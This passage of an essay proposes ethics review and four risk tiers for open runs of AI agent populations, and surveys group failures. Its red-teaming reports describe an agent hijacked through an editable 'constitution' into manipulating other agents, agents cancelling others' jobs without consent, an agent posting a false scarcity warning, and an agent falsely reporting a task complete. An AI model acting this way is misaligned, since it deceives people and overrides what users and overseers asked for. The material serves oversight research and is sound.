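A university could require its ethics board to review any run with outward actions, whether or not it has human subjects. American boards have at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution, and can forbid a study from starting. Review would take staff time and often involve waiting for a monthly meeting. The main weakness is expertise, since a board that is good at judging consent forms may have nobody who can read an agent's permissions. The university would also have to make the board's decisions about these runs binding. In Zurich, the committee saw that the Reddit experiment was difficult but could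 only make recommendations.

Another approach, tried at Stanford, is to make funding depend on review. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of the Ethics and Society Review, a faculty panel for research that might harm society without involving human subjects. A large AI institute at the university would not release a grant until the researchers had completed the review.

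Applicants submit a short statement with their proposal, describing the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They must also state principles for reducing those risks and show how the research design applies them. The panel added this requirement because early applicants tended to name a problem and then argue that it was unlikely. At least two panellists read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective, and privately score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel discusses the most worrying cases and can ask researchers to respond before it makes a recommendation to the funder, which makes the final decision.

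The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked for a further response on all six large grants and on ten of the 35 small ones (29%), and eventually supported every project. One team building AI tutors committed to a design that assumes a teacher is in the room. Another, working on sensors that detect stress in employees, promised to explain its privacy features in its papers, which seems a rather weak answer to the worry that employers would use the sensors for surveillance.

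Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced their design, rising to 67% among those who had been through a further round, and all were willing to do it again. The survey relied on researchers' own accounts of their projects, with no comparison group or earlier survey, and some participants had applied partly because the programme included ethics review. The evaluation shows that researchers will tolerate this kind of review and often find it useful, but it doesn't show that the review prevents harm.

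The review continued after its pilot. Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF’s Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024) draws on five years of running it as a condition of the institute's grants. The European Union has also tied ethics review to funding, on a larger scale. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes a procedure that covered every proposal in line for funding, with at least two outside experts for each full screening. Many other funders ask only about a project's broader impact. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that their wording stresses public benefit, which gives applicants little incentive to mention possible harms.

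Many operators of agent populations don't need a grant, so review through funding doesn't cover them. Moltbook, for example, began with a Mac mini. Stanford's panel also checks on projects through annual reports to the funder, but an open run can begin and end several times in a year.

The committees that oversee genetic research in biology may be a better model. American institutions that receive money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for work with recombinant or synthetic DNA must have an *institutional biosafety committee*, which oversees all such work there, whoever pays for it. The committee has at least five members, at least two of them from outside the institution to represent the interests of the surrounding community. It checks the containment level, from 1 to 4, and must approve the riskier experiments before they begin. NIH can suspend or withdraw funding from an institution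 that breaks the rules.

A biosafety committee is close to what an open run needs, because it considers what could escape and whom it could reach, even when no one is a research subject. But populations of agents have no accepted equivalent of the risk groups that biologists can look up for organisms. Proper biosafety oversight also requires training, inspections and specialist staff, and private companies without NIH money can largely ignore the system. Universities should copy the structure, especially the outside members, but expertise in pathogens does not by itself qualify someone to review agents.

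A company can set up its own panel and decide which projects the panel reviews. Microsoft's research arm has had an ethics review programme since 2013, and Bernstein and colleagues credit it with covering effects on communities as well as individuals. An internal panel can work quickly and see confidential details that the company wouldn't show an outsider, but it has power only as long as management respects its decisions. In 2022 a majority of the outside ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, advised against even a limited pilot of Taser-armed drones. The chief executive announced plans for the drones anyway, nine members resigned, and the company paused the project. So that members don't have to resign to be heard, a company should put the panel's power to refuse a run in writing before the first difficult case.

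Hobbyists have none of these bodies. A reasonable substitute would be to have one experienced person with no stake in the run review it, and to register it publicly. This is a proposal, though scientists already register study plans in advance on free public sites. The registration would give the purpose of the run, the accounts and tools the agents have, the stopping rules, the reviewer's name and a contact address for complaints. The reviewer would spend a few hours looking for ways the agents could reach people the operator hadn't considered. Ideally, the reviewer could also shut down the run.

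The reviewer may be a friend who doesn't want to spoil the fun, and careless operators are the least likely to register at all. Publishing the reviewer's name at least gives the reviewer some reason to be careful. It also gives bystanders someone to contact, which people who receive an agent's email often lack.

### Checks by model providers and hosts

Unlike a committee reading a plan, model providers can see much of what the agents are doing. The usage policies of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit fraud, spam and deceptive impersonation, and apply from a customer's first request. Enforcement usually starts with an automated warning or a complaint, which the provider's staff investigate. They can suspend the account, which stops any population of agents that depends on it. This oversight places almost no burden on a law-abiding operator.

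However, the provider's check normally comes after launch. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign in which its Claude model was doing most of the work. The company banned accounts as it identified them over the next ten days, but the hackers had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few. A badly planned social experiment would be harder to spot than a hacking campaign, because each message might look harmless alone. A provider sees only part of a population that uses several companies' models, and nothing of one that runs on downloaded models. It also has a commercial reason not to question a good customer too closely.

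Hosts have similar powers. Under the terms of Agento, a small company that hosts agents, any violation by an agent counts as a violation by the customer. Customers must also follow the rules of Agento's infrastructure provider, Hetzner, so a complaint can reach an operator through two companies. Blocks, a platform for agents, can remove agents or restrict access at its sole discretion.

These powers are broad but come with no duty to examine a run before it starts. Terms of service also protect the host first, and the host may never learn that an agent wasted a bystander's afternoon. Reddit banned accounts from the Zurich experiment only after the researchers had finished. A reviewer should still read the terms of every service the agents will use, because a host could stop a run that breaks them at any time.

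### Conferences and journals

Conferences and journals can refuse to publish a study, which matters a great deal to academics and hardly at all to a startup. They rely on volunteer reviewers, who usually see the work after it is finished. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, examined what happened to papers that reviewers had flagged for ethics at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. They collected 47,893 submissions and found 2,498 with flags, of which 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. They then matched 446 of these papers to later public versions and compared the parts relevant to each ethical concern:

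| What changed after the ethics flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34.3% |
| The methods, the procedures or both | 76 | 17.0% |

The team also read 25 complete review histories and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then omitted them from the next version. In most of these cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. The study leaves out projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag and papers the conference accepted, so it may understate the effect of review. Some flags were probably mistaken too. Even so, 17% is low for a system meant to change research. The most likely explanation is timing, because reviewers see a paper about an open run only after the agents have sent their emails.

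Nishi and colleagues recommend an ethics submission before the full paper. They also recommend requiring researchers who resubmit a paper to disclose any earlier ethics flags confidentially. The ethics submission would help more with experiments on agent populations, provided it came before the experiment started.

A conference also can't rely on researchers' own descriptions of their data. Manik and Wang (2026) state in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* that their dataset "contains no human-generated content" and that they collected no personal data. But Wiz showed that people could post while posing as agents, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found email addresses in the posts they collected. A reviewer who accepted Manik and Wang's statement would have had no reason to ask about either problem.

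### The NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The initiative supports industry standards and open protocols for agents, and research on their security and identity. By that spring, it had produced more requests for ideas than rules. NIST had asked the public how to secure agents, published a concept paper on how to identify agents and control what they may access, and planned discussions with industry about barriers to adoption.

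NIST's work on standards for agent identity and permissions could eventually help reviewers a great deal. If agents carried a reliable identity, a bystander could find out who was responsible for an email, and a host could tell whether 88 agents had the same owner or different ones. A permissions standard would also let a reviewer check a list rather than interpret each operator's improvised setup. But NIST doesn't license experiments, and its standards are normally voluntary. Meeting a good identity standard also wouldn't stop an agent from wasting many people's time.

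### The case against more review

The best evidence of review delays comes from medicine. Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) submitted one low-risk observational study to the boards of 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The process took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months. One board exempted the study, ten gave it a shorter review, 31 required a full review and one rejected it as too risky. A similar delay would rule out many agent experiments, because the models would be obsolete before the run began.

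A second worry is scope creep. In *Mission Creep in the IRB World* (2006), Gunsalus and colleagues argued that American boards were taking on too much low-risk work and paying more attention to documentation than to hard ethical questions. A panel that considers harm to "society" has an even wider remit and could block research because its members dislike the topic. Stanford's panel has not done this so far, but its members disagreed about how readily to recommend rejection.

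It is also uncertain whether all this work makes anyone safer. Abbott and Grady (2011) reviewed 43 empirical studies of American ethics boards and found considerable evidence that boards differ in their decisions and speed, but hardly any on how well they protect participants. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that for some researchers approval has become a "tick box" exercise. Schlicht could have filled in an excellent form about Moltbook's social risks and still left its database open.

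Finally, review favours large organisations. A leading AI company can pay a permanent panel and spread the cost over hundreds of runs, while a student with ten agents may give up on the experiment. That would be a loss, since independent operators study things that companies have little reason to publish.

These objections apply strongly to sending every run to a committee, but much less to a short review of runs that can affect outsiders. Most closed simulations could go ahead with little or no outside review, and reviewers could have a fixed deadline of a few days for the rest. Even Stanford's panel passed 25 of its 35 small grants without requiring a response. Much of the delay in the clinic study came from asking 43 boards the same question, and making a single reviewer responsible would avoid that. Scope creep is easier to control if the reviewer considers only the effects of the run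 itself, not whether the world would be better without the technology.

The doubt about effectiveness is harder to answer, because nobody has shown that any of these reviewers reduces harm from agent populations. The best reply is to make review practical by having someone test the setup as well as read about it. Dawson and colleagues would also add a review afterwards, which suits open-ended runs because much of the design emerges only once the agents are running. That later review would also gradually supply some of the missing evidence.

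### A reviewer for each kind of operator

The assignments below are a proposal, not established practice. They apply to open runs, and the amount of work would depend on the run's review tier. In every case, the reviewer should be able to block the launch or at least publish an objection.

| Operator | Proposed reviewer |
|---|---|
| University team | The ethics board, with authority over runs that have no human subjects and a member who has operated agents |
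| Charity or laboratory with a grant | A panel appointed by the funder, on the Stanford model, with payment conditional on its review |
| Large company | An internal panel with outside members and a written power to refuse |
| Startup | One paid outside reviewer with security experience |
| Government evaluator | Its internal board, plus a reviewer from another public body |
| Hobbyist | One independent peer, plus public registration |
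| Platform where many people bring agents | An outside security reviewer, with the platform treated as an operator in its own right |

The last row would have covered Moltbook, whose owners could each have had a careful reviewer without anyone checking the shared database.

Hobbyists and startups could still ignore the proposal, and model providers are in the best position to change that. A provider could ask any customer whose agents contact large numbers of strangers to name a reviewer and an emergency contact. The provider wouldn't need to judge the experiment, and the request would reach many people who have never heard of an ethics board. Operators who use downloaded models would not be covered unless their hosts made the same request.

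## Matching the depth of review to the risk

Most closed simulations need very little review, but a run like Moltbook needed much more than it got. A *review tier* is how much scrutiny a proposed run gets, based on the harm it could do. The four tiers below are a proposal, not established practice. Their basic idea comes from laboratory biology, and two self-running programs from the early internet help show which features of a run a reviewer should rate.

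### Biosafety levels

Biologists match the precautions in a laboratory to the danger of the work. The American manual has four *biosafety levels*, BSL-1 to BSL-4 (ABSA International, *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, 2021). At level 1, a student can handle a harmless strain of bacteria on an open bench. At level 4, staff who work with viruses such as Ebola wear air-supplied suits or use sealed cabinets. According to CDC and NIH's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2007), containment covers working practices, safety equipment and the building itself. A laboratory therefore can't reach a higher level through better equipment alone.

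Biosafety levels save each laboratory from inventing its own precautions, but they are easy to misuse. The World Health Organization warns in a draft of its biosafety manual against assuming that a microbe's risk group directly determines the laboratory's level, because the procedure and the competence of the staff matter too. The equivalent mistake with agents would be to set the review tier by the model alone. A model that is nearly harmless in a simulated town can be a nuisance to real people if it has an email account and a list of strangers to contact.

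CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* gives "protocol-driven risk assessment" as its core principle. An open-ended run has hardly any protocol, so a reviewer has to assess the risks of what the setup permits instead.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, he wanted to demonstrate weak network security and meant the worm to use little computing time. Before copying itself, the worm checked whether a machine already had a copy. Morris worried that programmers would block it by faking a "yes", so he made it copy itself anyway every seventh time it got a yes. He underestimated how often the worm would check the same machine, and the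 extra copies crashed computers around the country.

The worm infected up to 6,000 computers within hours, according to *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. In testimony, GAO put the whole internet at just over 60,000 machines, so the worm may have reached almost a tenth of it. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for killing it, but they arrived too late because the worm had clogged the network. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. The worm did no permanent damage, though GAO concluded that a few changes to the program could have made it far more destructive.

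Morris had thought about how to limit the worm. He expected a routine shutdown every week or two to clear it from each machine, and his check was supposed to prevent duplicates. But he got one number wrong, had deliberately made the program hard to kill, and had no separate way to stop it. *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989) reports that Cornell's investigators found "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences. They also noted that Morris had explored security flaws without clear ground rules or guidance from his mentors.

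### Tierra and the argument for containment

A year later the biologist Thomas Ray planned an experiment that could have done more harm. He wanted self-copying programs to evolve in real machine code on an isolated computer, with metal bars over its disk drive and serial port. *Artificial life* (Levy, 1992) describes how two researchers at Los Alamos, Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer, suggested a safer design. Ray could simulate an imaginary computer with its own machine language, so that a program taken out of the simulation would not work anywhere else.

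Ray called the system Tierra and began its first run, in January 1990, with a single program of 80 instructions. Parasites soon appeared that had 45 instructions and reproduced by using the copying code of larger programs. Ray had not designed them, but their appearance did not weaken the containment, because the containment never depended on predicting what would evolve.

Ray (1995), in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, then suggested letting such programs evolve across the internet, on spare processor time from thousands of machines. His case for its safety, in *Containment* (1995), went roughly as follows:

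1. Outside the simulated computer, the organisms are only data and cannot run.
2. They never touch the real network. Tierra's own software carries every message between machines, and that software does not evolve.
3. The software puts a hard limit on how much each organism can send, so a mutant can't flood the network.
4. An independent security expert, Tsutomu Shimomura, would review the project.

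People had to install the Tierra software before their machines could take part. Ray's *Network Tierra FAQ* explains that if an organism chose a network address outside the experiment, Tierra would substitute the closest participating address. *A network experiment* describes a moderate-sized trial on computers that institutions had volunteered.

Ray compared the messages of his Tierra organisms to email, which people fill with uncontrolled and sometimes malicious content without disrupting the network, because it is "just data". This is a good argument for Tierra but a much weaker one for language agents, because email can still harm the person who reads it. An agent's message can likewise do harm when someone believes it or another agent follows it as an instruction, however well the operator has isolated the agent's software.

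The second and third steps still transfer well. Tierra's limits were in software that the organisms could not change, whereas the AI Village's rule about asking before contacting strangers is an instruction in a prompt. An operator can likewise control access to the agents' mailboxes with software that the agents cannot change.

### Six factors

The reviewer rates a run from 1 to 4 on each of six factors.

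| Factor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where agents can write | Only the operator's environment | Outside it, after a person approves each action | Named outside services, without approval | Any website or outside system |
| Whom they can contact | Nobody outside the operator's team | Participants, or strangers through approved messages | Strangers, without approval | Strangers whom the run is meant to deceive or pressure |
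| Outward actions by the whole population | None | Up to 200 a day | Up to 1,000 a day | More, or no enforced limit |
| Duration and self-alteration | Any length, if the run is closed | Up to 30 days, with fixed instructions | Longer, or agents can edit their instructions | Agents can widen their own permissions or launch copies |
| Time needed to stop everything | Minutes | An hour | A day, or only with another company's help | Unknown, or copies could survive |
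| Model safeguards | In place | Weakened or removed in a closed run | Weakened in an open run | Removed in an open run |

The cut-offs of 200 messages and 30 days are judgements, and no experiment supports those exact numbers. Operators should expect to revise them.

*Where agents can write* determines how far a mistake can spread. An untested boundary should count as open, as the break-in by OpenAI's sandboxed agents showed. *Whom they can contact* needs a separate rating because agents can mislead or upset people, and because a stranger's reply goes back into the agents' prompts.

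The third factor is the number and speed of the agents' outward actions. The number of agents is not counted, because even ten thousand agents in a sealed simulation affect nobody outside it. Speed matters because people need time to respond. GAO found that sites were reporting the Morris worm within an hour of its appearance, which left little time for anyone to decide what to do.

Small faults have more time to repeat in a long run. In the two-week test reported in *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues told agents to check their email and respond when appropriate. The agents kept answering messages they had already answered because nobody had specified when to stop, and the researchers spent several days refining the instruction. The agents could also edit their own operating instructions, so the setup a reviewer approves for such a run may no longer be in place by the second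 week. Memory files can also act as instructions, since an agent can leave itself what amounts to an order. The operator should therefore at least keep the original instructions in a file that the agents can't change.

*Time needed to stop everything* is counted from the decision to stop until the last outward action. The software in that test woke each agent every 30 minutes by default and could also run scheduled tasks, so closing the chat would not have been enough to stop an agent. *Model safeguards* are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Researchers sometimes have good reason to remove them, but in an open run they may be the last protection left if the operator's own limits fail.

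### The worst factor sets the tier

A run's tier is the highest of its six ratings. For example, a run that nobody knows how to stop might score 4 for that risk and 1 on everything else. Its average of 1.5 looks reassuring, but the low scores don't make the run easier to stop.

US federal agencies have sorted their computer systems this way for two decades. Under the standard described in Route Fifty's *NIST completes new security standard* (2003), a whole system is rated high if it contains even one type of high-impact information. *Selecting security control baselines* calls this the "high water mark" and applies it across confidentiality, integrity and availability.

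The closest published scheme for agents, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), uses the same principle. It scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, and a single 3 puts the agent in the top tier. In one example, a decision support tool averages only 1.42 but gets the strictest controls because it handles regulated data. *Recursive Governance* (2026) instead combines impact (1 to 10), autonomy (1 to 5) and a weighted, capped score for the agent's tools into one number. That number is useful for ranking hundreds of agents at a bank, but when reviewers are deciding whether a run may start, the worst rating is easier to check and harder to offset with low ratings elsewhere.

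The rule can rate too many agents as high-risk. Of the seven example agents that Liu and colleagues score, four land in the top tier and none in the lowest. Even a coding tool that only suggests text ends up in the middle. Liu and colleagues argue that strict early review leads to better products in the long run, but they offer little evidence. If nearly everything is rated high-risk, reviewers can't tell where to spend their time, and operators have a strong incentive to understate risks in their answers.

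A single doubtful score can also change the result. In Liu and colleagues' rubric, agents with full authority to execute transactions score 3 for authority, but their example of an agent that makes purchases and payments scores 1 and is placed in the middle tier. Correcting that score to 3 would move the agent to the top tier.

CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022) rejects the high water mark for American national security systems, but for a different reason. It keeps the ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability separate because this matches safeguards to the actual problem and leaves less to adjust afterwards. For civilian agencies, *RA-2 Security Categorization* describes a further round of sorting to recover some of the detail lost under the high water mark.

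A reviewer can get most of the benefits of both approaches by using the worst of the six ratings to decide who must approve the run, and all six to decide which precautions it needs. For example, a run that reaches tier 3 only because it lasts three months mainly needs regular rechecks, while a run that gets there because its agents email strangers needs a person to review the emails.

The rule still treats a run with one score of 3 the same as a run with six, although the second is worse. It also misses dangers that arise only when agents are in a group. Liu and colleagues give a multi-agent system the highest tier of any of its members, which doesn't catch these dangers when each agent looks safe alone.

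### Where the published scales disagree

Several research teams have published scales of agent autonomy, but a low level on such a scale doesn't necessarily mean low risk. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the top level, the user can only watch and press an emergency off-switch. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's skill and its surroundings. It accepts that even the top level may be justified in a closed environment, which is why the six factors don't penalise a closed run for lacking supervision.

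Other scales measure competence, such as Reuth Mirsky's, which runs from 0 to 5. Shapira and colleagues put their agents at level 2 because the agents could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. Yet these agents had email accounts, unrestricted command-line access and, in some cases, administrator rights, and one disabled its own email client to protect a stranger's secret. An agent gets a lower rating on this scale for lacking a skill that would make it safer, so reviewers should not treat a 2 as evidence of low risk.

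Researchers don't even agree on whether any existing agents have reached the highest level of autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while Liu and colleagues place most self-directed business agents at the highest of Feng's levels. *Defining AI Agents* requires a fully autonomous agent to perform all tasks without oversight, whereas Feng's highest level requires only that nobody supervises the tasks the agent has.

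*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) avoids some of this confusion by rating what an organisation allows an agent to do, on a scale from A1 to A5. It predicts that most real applications will stay at A3 or below. The approach here is similar, since a reviewer can inspect permissions before launch.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) challenges the use of any single scale by rating systems on four separate axes: how much a system does alone, where it may work, what it may do and what contains it. It also argues that an agent at the highest autonomy tier, with a tested way of failing safely, may be safer than one a tier lower whose human backup is unreliable. This seems right, since a person who is supposed to step in provides very little protection if they are asleep. It is a good reason to rate the means of stopping an agent separately from its human supervision.

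### Four tiers and their documents

Each tier includes the documents of the tiers below it. The reviewer is the person or panel proposed earlier for each kind of operator.

| Tier | Who decides | What the operator must add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-certification | The operator | One signed page with the purpose, tools, six ratings, result of a boundary check, and stopping rule |
| 2. Peer check | A reviewer who reads the documents and can object within a few days | A list of people the run could affect, the maximum number of outward messages, and a public contact address |
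| 3. Tested review | A reviewer who also tests the setup and can block the launch | Test results, a schedule for monitoring, and a plan for cleaning up |
| 4. Independent approval with a live monitor | A reviewer from outside the operator's organisation | A rota of monitors with written authority to stop the run, an incident plan, and permission from the owners of any systems the agents will attack |

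The first tier should take about an hour. It relies on the operator's honesty, and a careless operator will probably rate a run's risk too low, but the signed page still gives a later investigator a record to compare with what happened.

At tier 4, the monitor must watch while the agents are working and be able to end the run without asking the operator. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that regulators should be able to observe a system's behaviour during operation, possibly with authority to suspend it, instead of relying on reports afterwards. Liu and colleagues also reserve outside validation and continuous monitoring for their top tier. They list a kill switch only from the middle tier upwards, which seems too high a threshold because a switch takes little effort to add to a small simulation.

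### Three runs sorted

The first run is a closed town of 25 agents, much like Smallville. The agents can move around and talk to one another, but have no internet access. Every factor rates 1, so the operator confirms that the agents cannot reach an outside address, signs the page and starts the run. If the agents could browse the web, the run would lose that rating until someone showed that they couldn't submit forms or hide text in the addresses they visited. A low tier doesn't exempt the run from any ethics board approval it needs.

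In the second, a hobbyist runs 50 agents for 30 days, giving them email accounts and access to a public forum. The agents can't edit their instructions, the model's safeguards are on, and one switch cuts off every account within minutes. The hobbyist limits each agent to four outward messages a day, including replies.

A reviewer can work out the run's *exposure*, meaning the most outward messages it could send if every agent used its full allowance:

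- 50 agents × 4 messages = 200 messages a day
- 200 messages × 30 days = 6,000 messages in all

This is the maximum number of messages the run could send. The number of people affected could be higher or lower, because a thousand people may read one forum post and one shopkeeper may get 40 emails. If each message took one person two minutes to read, the run could take up 200 hours of other people's time.

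The limit of 200 messages a day holds only if the mail and posting software enforces it. If the count resets at midnight, the population can send 200 messages just before and another 200 just after. Applying the limit to any 24-hour period prevents this.

The run rates 3 for where the agents write and whom they contact, because they reach strangers without approval. It rates 2 for volume and duration, and 1 for stopping and safeguards. The highest rating sets the tier, rather than the average of 2, so the run is in tier 3 and a reviewer has to test the setup before launch.

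The hobbyist can move the run down to tier 2 by holding every message as a draft until a person approves it, which changes both 3s to 2s. Sending fewer messages would not lower the tier, because even 50 unapproved emails a day would still go to strangers.

At one minute per draft, approving 200 drafts a day takes three hours and 20 minutes, or 100 hours over the whole run. Feng and colleagues warn that disengaged users may start rubber-stamping, and a hobbyist who has read agents' emails for twelve evenings is likely to do so. Limiting each agent to one message per day would cut the work to 50 minutes a day and the exposure to 1,500 messages over the run. The reviewer should also check what happens to drafts nobody reads. *Recursive Governance* has an autonomy level at which actions go ahead after a timeout unless someone intervenes, and a queue that works this way doesn't count as approval.

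The third run is a laboratory test of agents with open internet access and their filters off. It rates 4 on where the agents can write and on safeguards, so it belongs in tier 4 even with five agents running for an hour. The laboratory could often learn much of what it wants by using copies of websites on a sealed network. That version drops to tier 2 once someone has tested the seal, if no other rating is above 2.

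A tier applies only to the setup that the reviewer saw. Feng and colleagues propose certificates for an agent's level of autonomy that developers would have to renew after changing the agent's tools or environment, and experimenters should have to renew their tier after similar changes. If the hobbyist switches off the approval queue on day 13, the run returns to tier 3 and has to pause until a reviewer has tested it.

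## What groups of agents do that tests of one agent miss

A review tier sets how closely reviewers examine a run, but not what they should look for. Tests of single agents are a poor guide, because a population can fail even when each agent in it behaves acceptably. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each had to choose a service to request, and some capacity went unused. Every prompt included a random number. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each agent got a different one, but the full set of prompts was identical in both arrangements. With two of the four models, the groups with varied numbers did markedly better, even though agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both arrangements, so testing the agents one at a time would have shown almost no difference.

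### Bad instructions, false agreement and loops

The two-week test by Shapira and colleagues in February 2026 is useful for finding group hazards because twenty AI researchers were trying to cause them. They targeted six agents with email accounts, each on its own virtual machine. Four agents ran Kimi K2.5 and shared a Discord server, and two ran Claude Opus 4.6 and used another. Some failures involved only one agent, as when an agent gave a stranger the contents of other people's emails, but several needed a second agent.

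One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text. The researcher then added invented holidays, including a "security test day" on which Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. Ash refused to follow the holidays about half the time, but always complied after the researcher reworded them. It sent another agent manipulative emails, and it removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. Ash also shared the link with another agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a possible way to influence that agent too.

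Useful knowledge spreads in the same way. An agent called Doug taught another agent, Mira, how to download research papers, and the two worked out why Doug's method failed on Mira's machine. An operator who blocked all sharing of instructions would lose some of the benefit of having a group.

Agents can also mistake each other's agreement for verification. A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe the email. But they checked it by asking the owner's Discord account whether the account was genuine, and an impostor using that account would also have said yes. One agent called the other's matching conclusion "good redundancy", but it added little protection because both agents relied on the same flawed check.

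Loops were easy to create. Two agents instructed to answer each other's messages kept going for about an hour and designed a coordination protocol along the way. In another test, an agent asked to monitor a file started two background programs with no end condition, then reported that the setup was complete. The researchers got the idea of testing for loops from a false alarm. An owner had panicked and taken down an agent that seemed stuck in a loop, then learned that a person had been prompting the conversation every few messages. The incident shows that someone watching a population of agents can easily misjudge what is keeping it active.

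Shapira and colleagues leave open who should answer for harm that several parties contribute to. In one case, after the two weeks ended, a researcher impersonated Ash's owner and told Ash that a named person was planning violence. Ash emailed the accusation to its contacts and tried to post it on Moltbook. The impersonator, the owner and the software's developers all contributed, and the chain would have been longer if other agents had repeated the claim. Before launch, a reviewer should make sure that someone could reconstruct the chain of messages afterwards, but doesn't need to settle who would be responsible.

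These cases show that the failures can happen, but they don't establish how often. The researchers attacked the agents repeatedly, ignored the software's advice against letting untrusted people talk to them, and started most of the agents' actions themselves. Several attacks failed. For example, an agent refused to broadcast a hidden malicious instruction to other agents, and Doug warned Mira that the same researcher was probing both of them. Mira promised to be more careful, though the researchers found no record of the new policy in its memory files.

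### Work that every agent leaves to another

Two sets of controlled experiments give a better idea of how large group effects can be. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

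No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 cost $500 each, which gives a minimum average of (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

The researchers ran each setup about 30 times with each of five models. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of them, the team's programs detected 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and only about 5 with the older Opus 4.1. But on a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't assume that a stronger model will make a safer team, or that a team that does well on one task will do well on another.

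Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to *diffusion of responsibility*, psychologists' term for people's tendency to leave a problem to others who could also deal with it. The coders concentrated on their own parts of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, notice that it would miss sick patients, or try to fix it when they did notice. Averaged across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, but the difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours.

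The explanation is less convincing for the news task, where the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model. Another Claude model labelled the transcripts with access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced the labels. The study also tested only Anthropic's models. It is still strong evidence that dividing a task among agents can leave no agent responsible for the whole.

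Giving the agents a group chat or having them review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable fix was to put one coder in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and have the manager write a safety specification for the whole team.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents with a single agent serving everyone, in 77 scenarios. The agents in a team worked for different people but had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. When they shared a computing budget, many did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the proportion of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, or fewer than two agents per team.

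In the same environment, agents running GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other agents' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while agents running Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher overall, so an operator who looks only at the group's total score could miss that some users were losing work they had asked for.

Agents also acted before messages reached them. In group food orders and travel bookings, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request was sent to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of team runs, but it reached that agent's prompt before the agent acted in at most 67%. When previously failed Opus 5 runs were repeated with a software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded. Without the check, 46% succeeded on a rerun, so luck explains much of the apparent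 success. Letting only one lead agent place the order did almost no better than rerunning, though a lead had helped the teams that shared a computing budget.

Some of these problems may come from poor instructions rather than from working in groups. In the clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents booked urgent patients successfully in 70.5% of cases, compared with 84.3% for a single agent. The teams reached 95.3% after the researchers told the agents to book before ending a call, act on information from relatives and stop offering alternatives to a same-day visit.

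### What agents pass on through shared records

Agents can influence one another long after a conversation ends. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world in which twenty agents start on a grid where food is usually scarce. Agents can reproduce, live for at most 100 time steps, and can leave written notes for others to read, copy and edit. The researchers ran eight versions five times each. Runs of the main version lasted 1,671 steps on average, more than sixteen full lifespans, so agents could read notes from others they had never met.

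Many notes were helpful, such as food maps and rules for sharing energy, but one agent posted a false warning that food was scarce in the south. Its reasoning shows that it wanted to keep competitors away. In another run, notices ordered "all beings" to report to a command post and threatened those who refused. Other agents responded with manifestos for independence.

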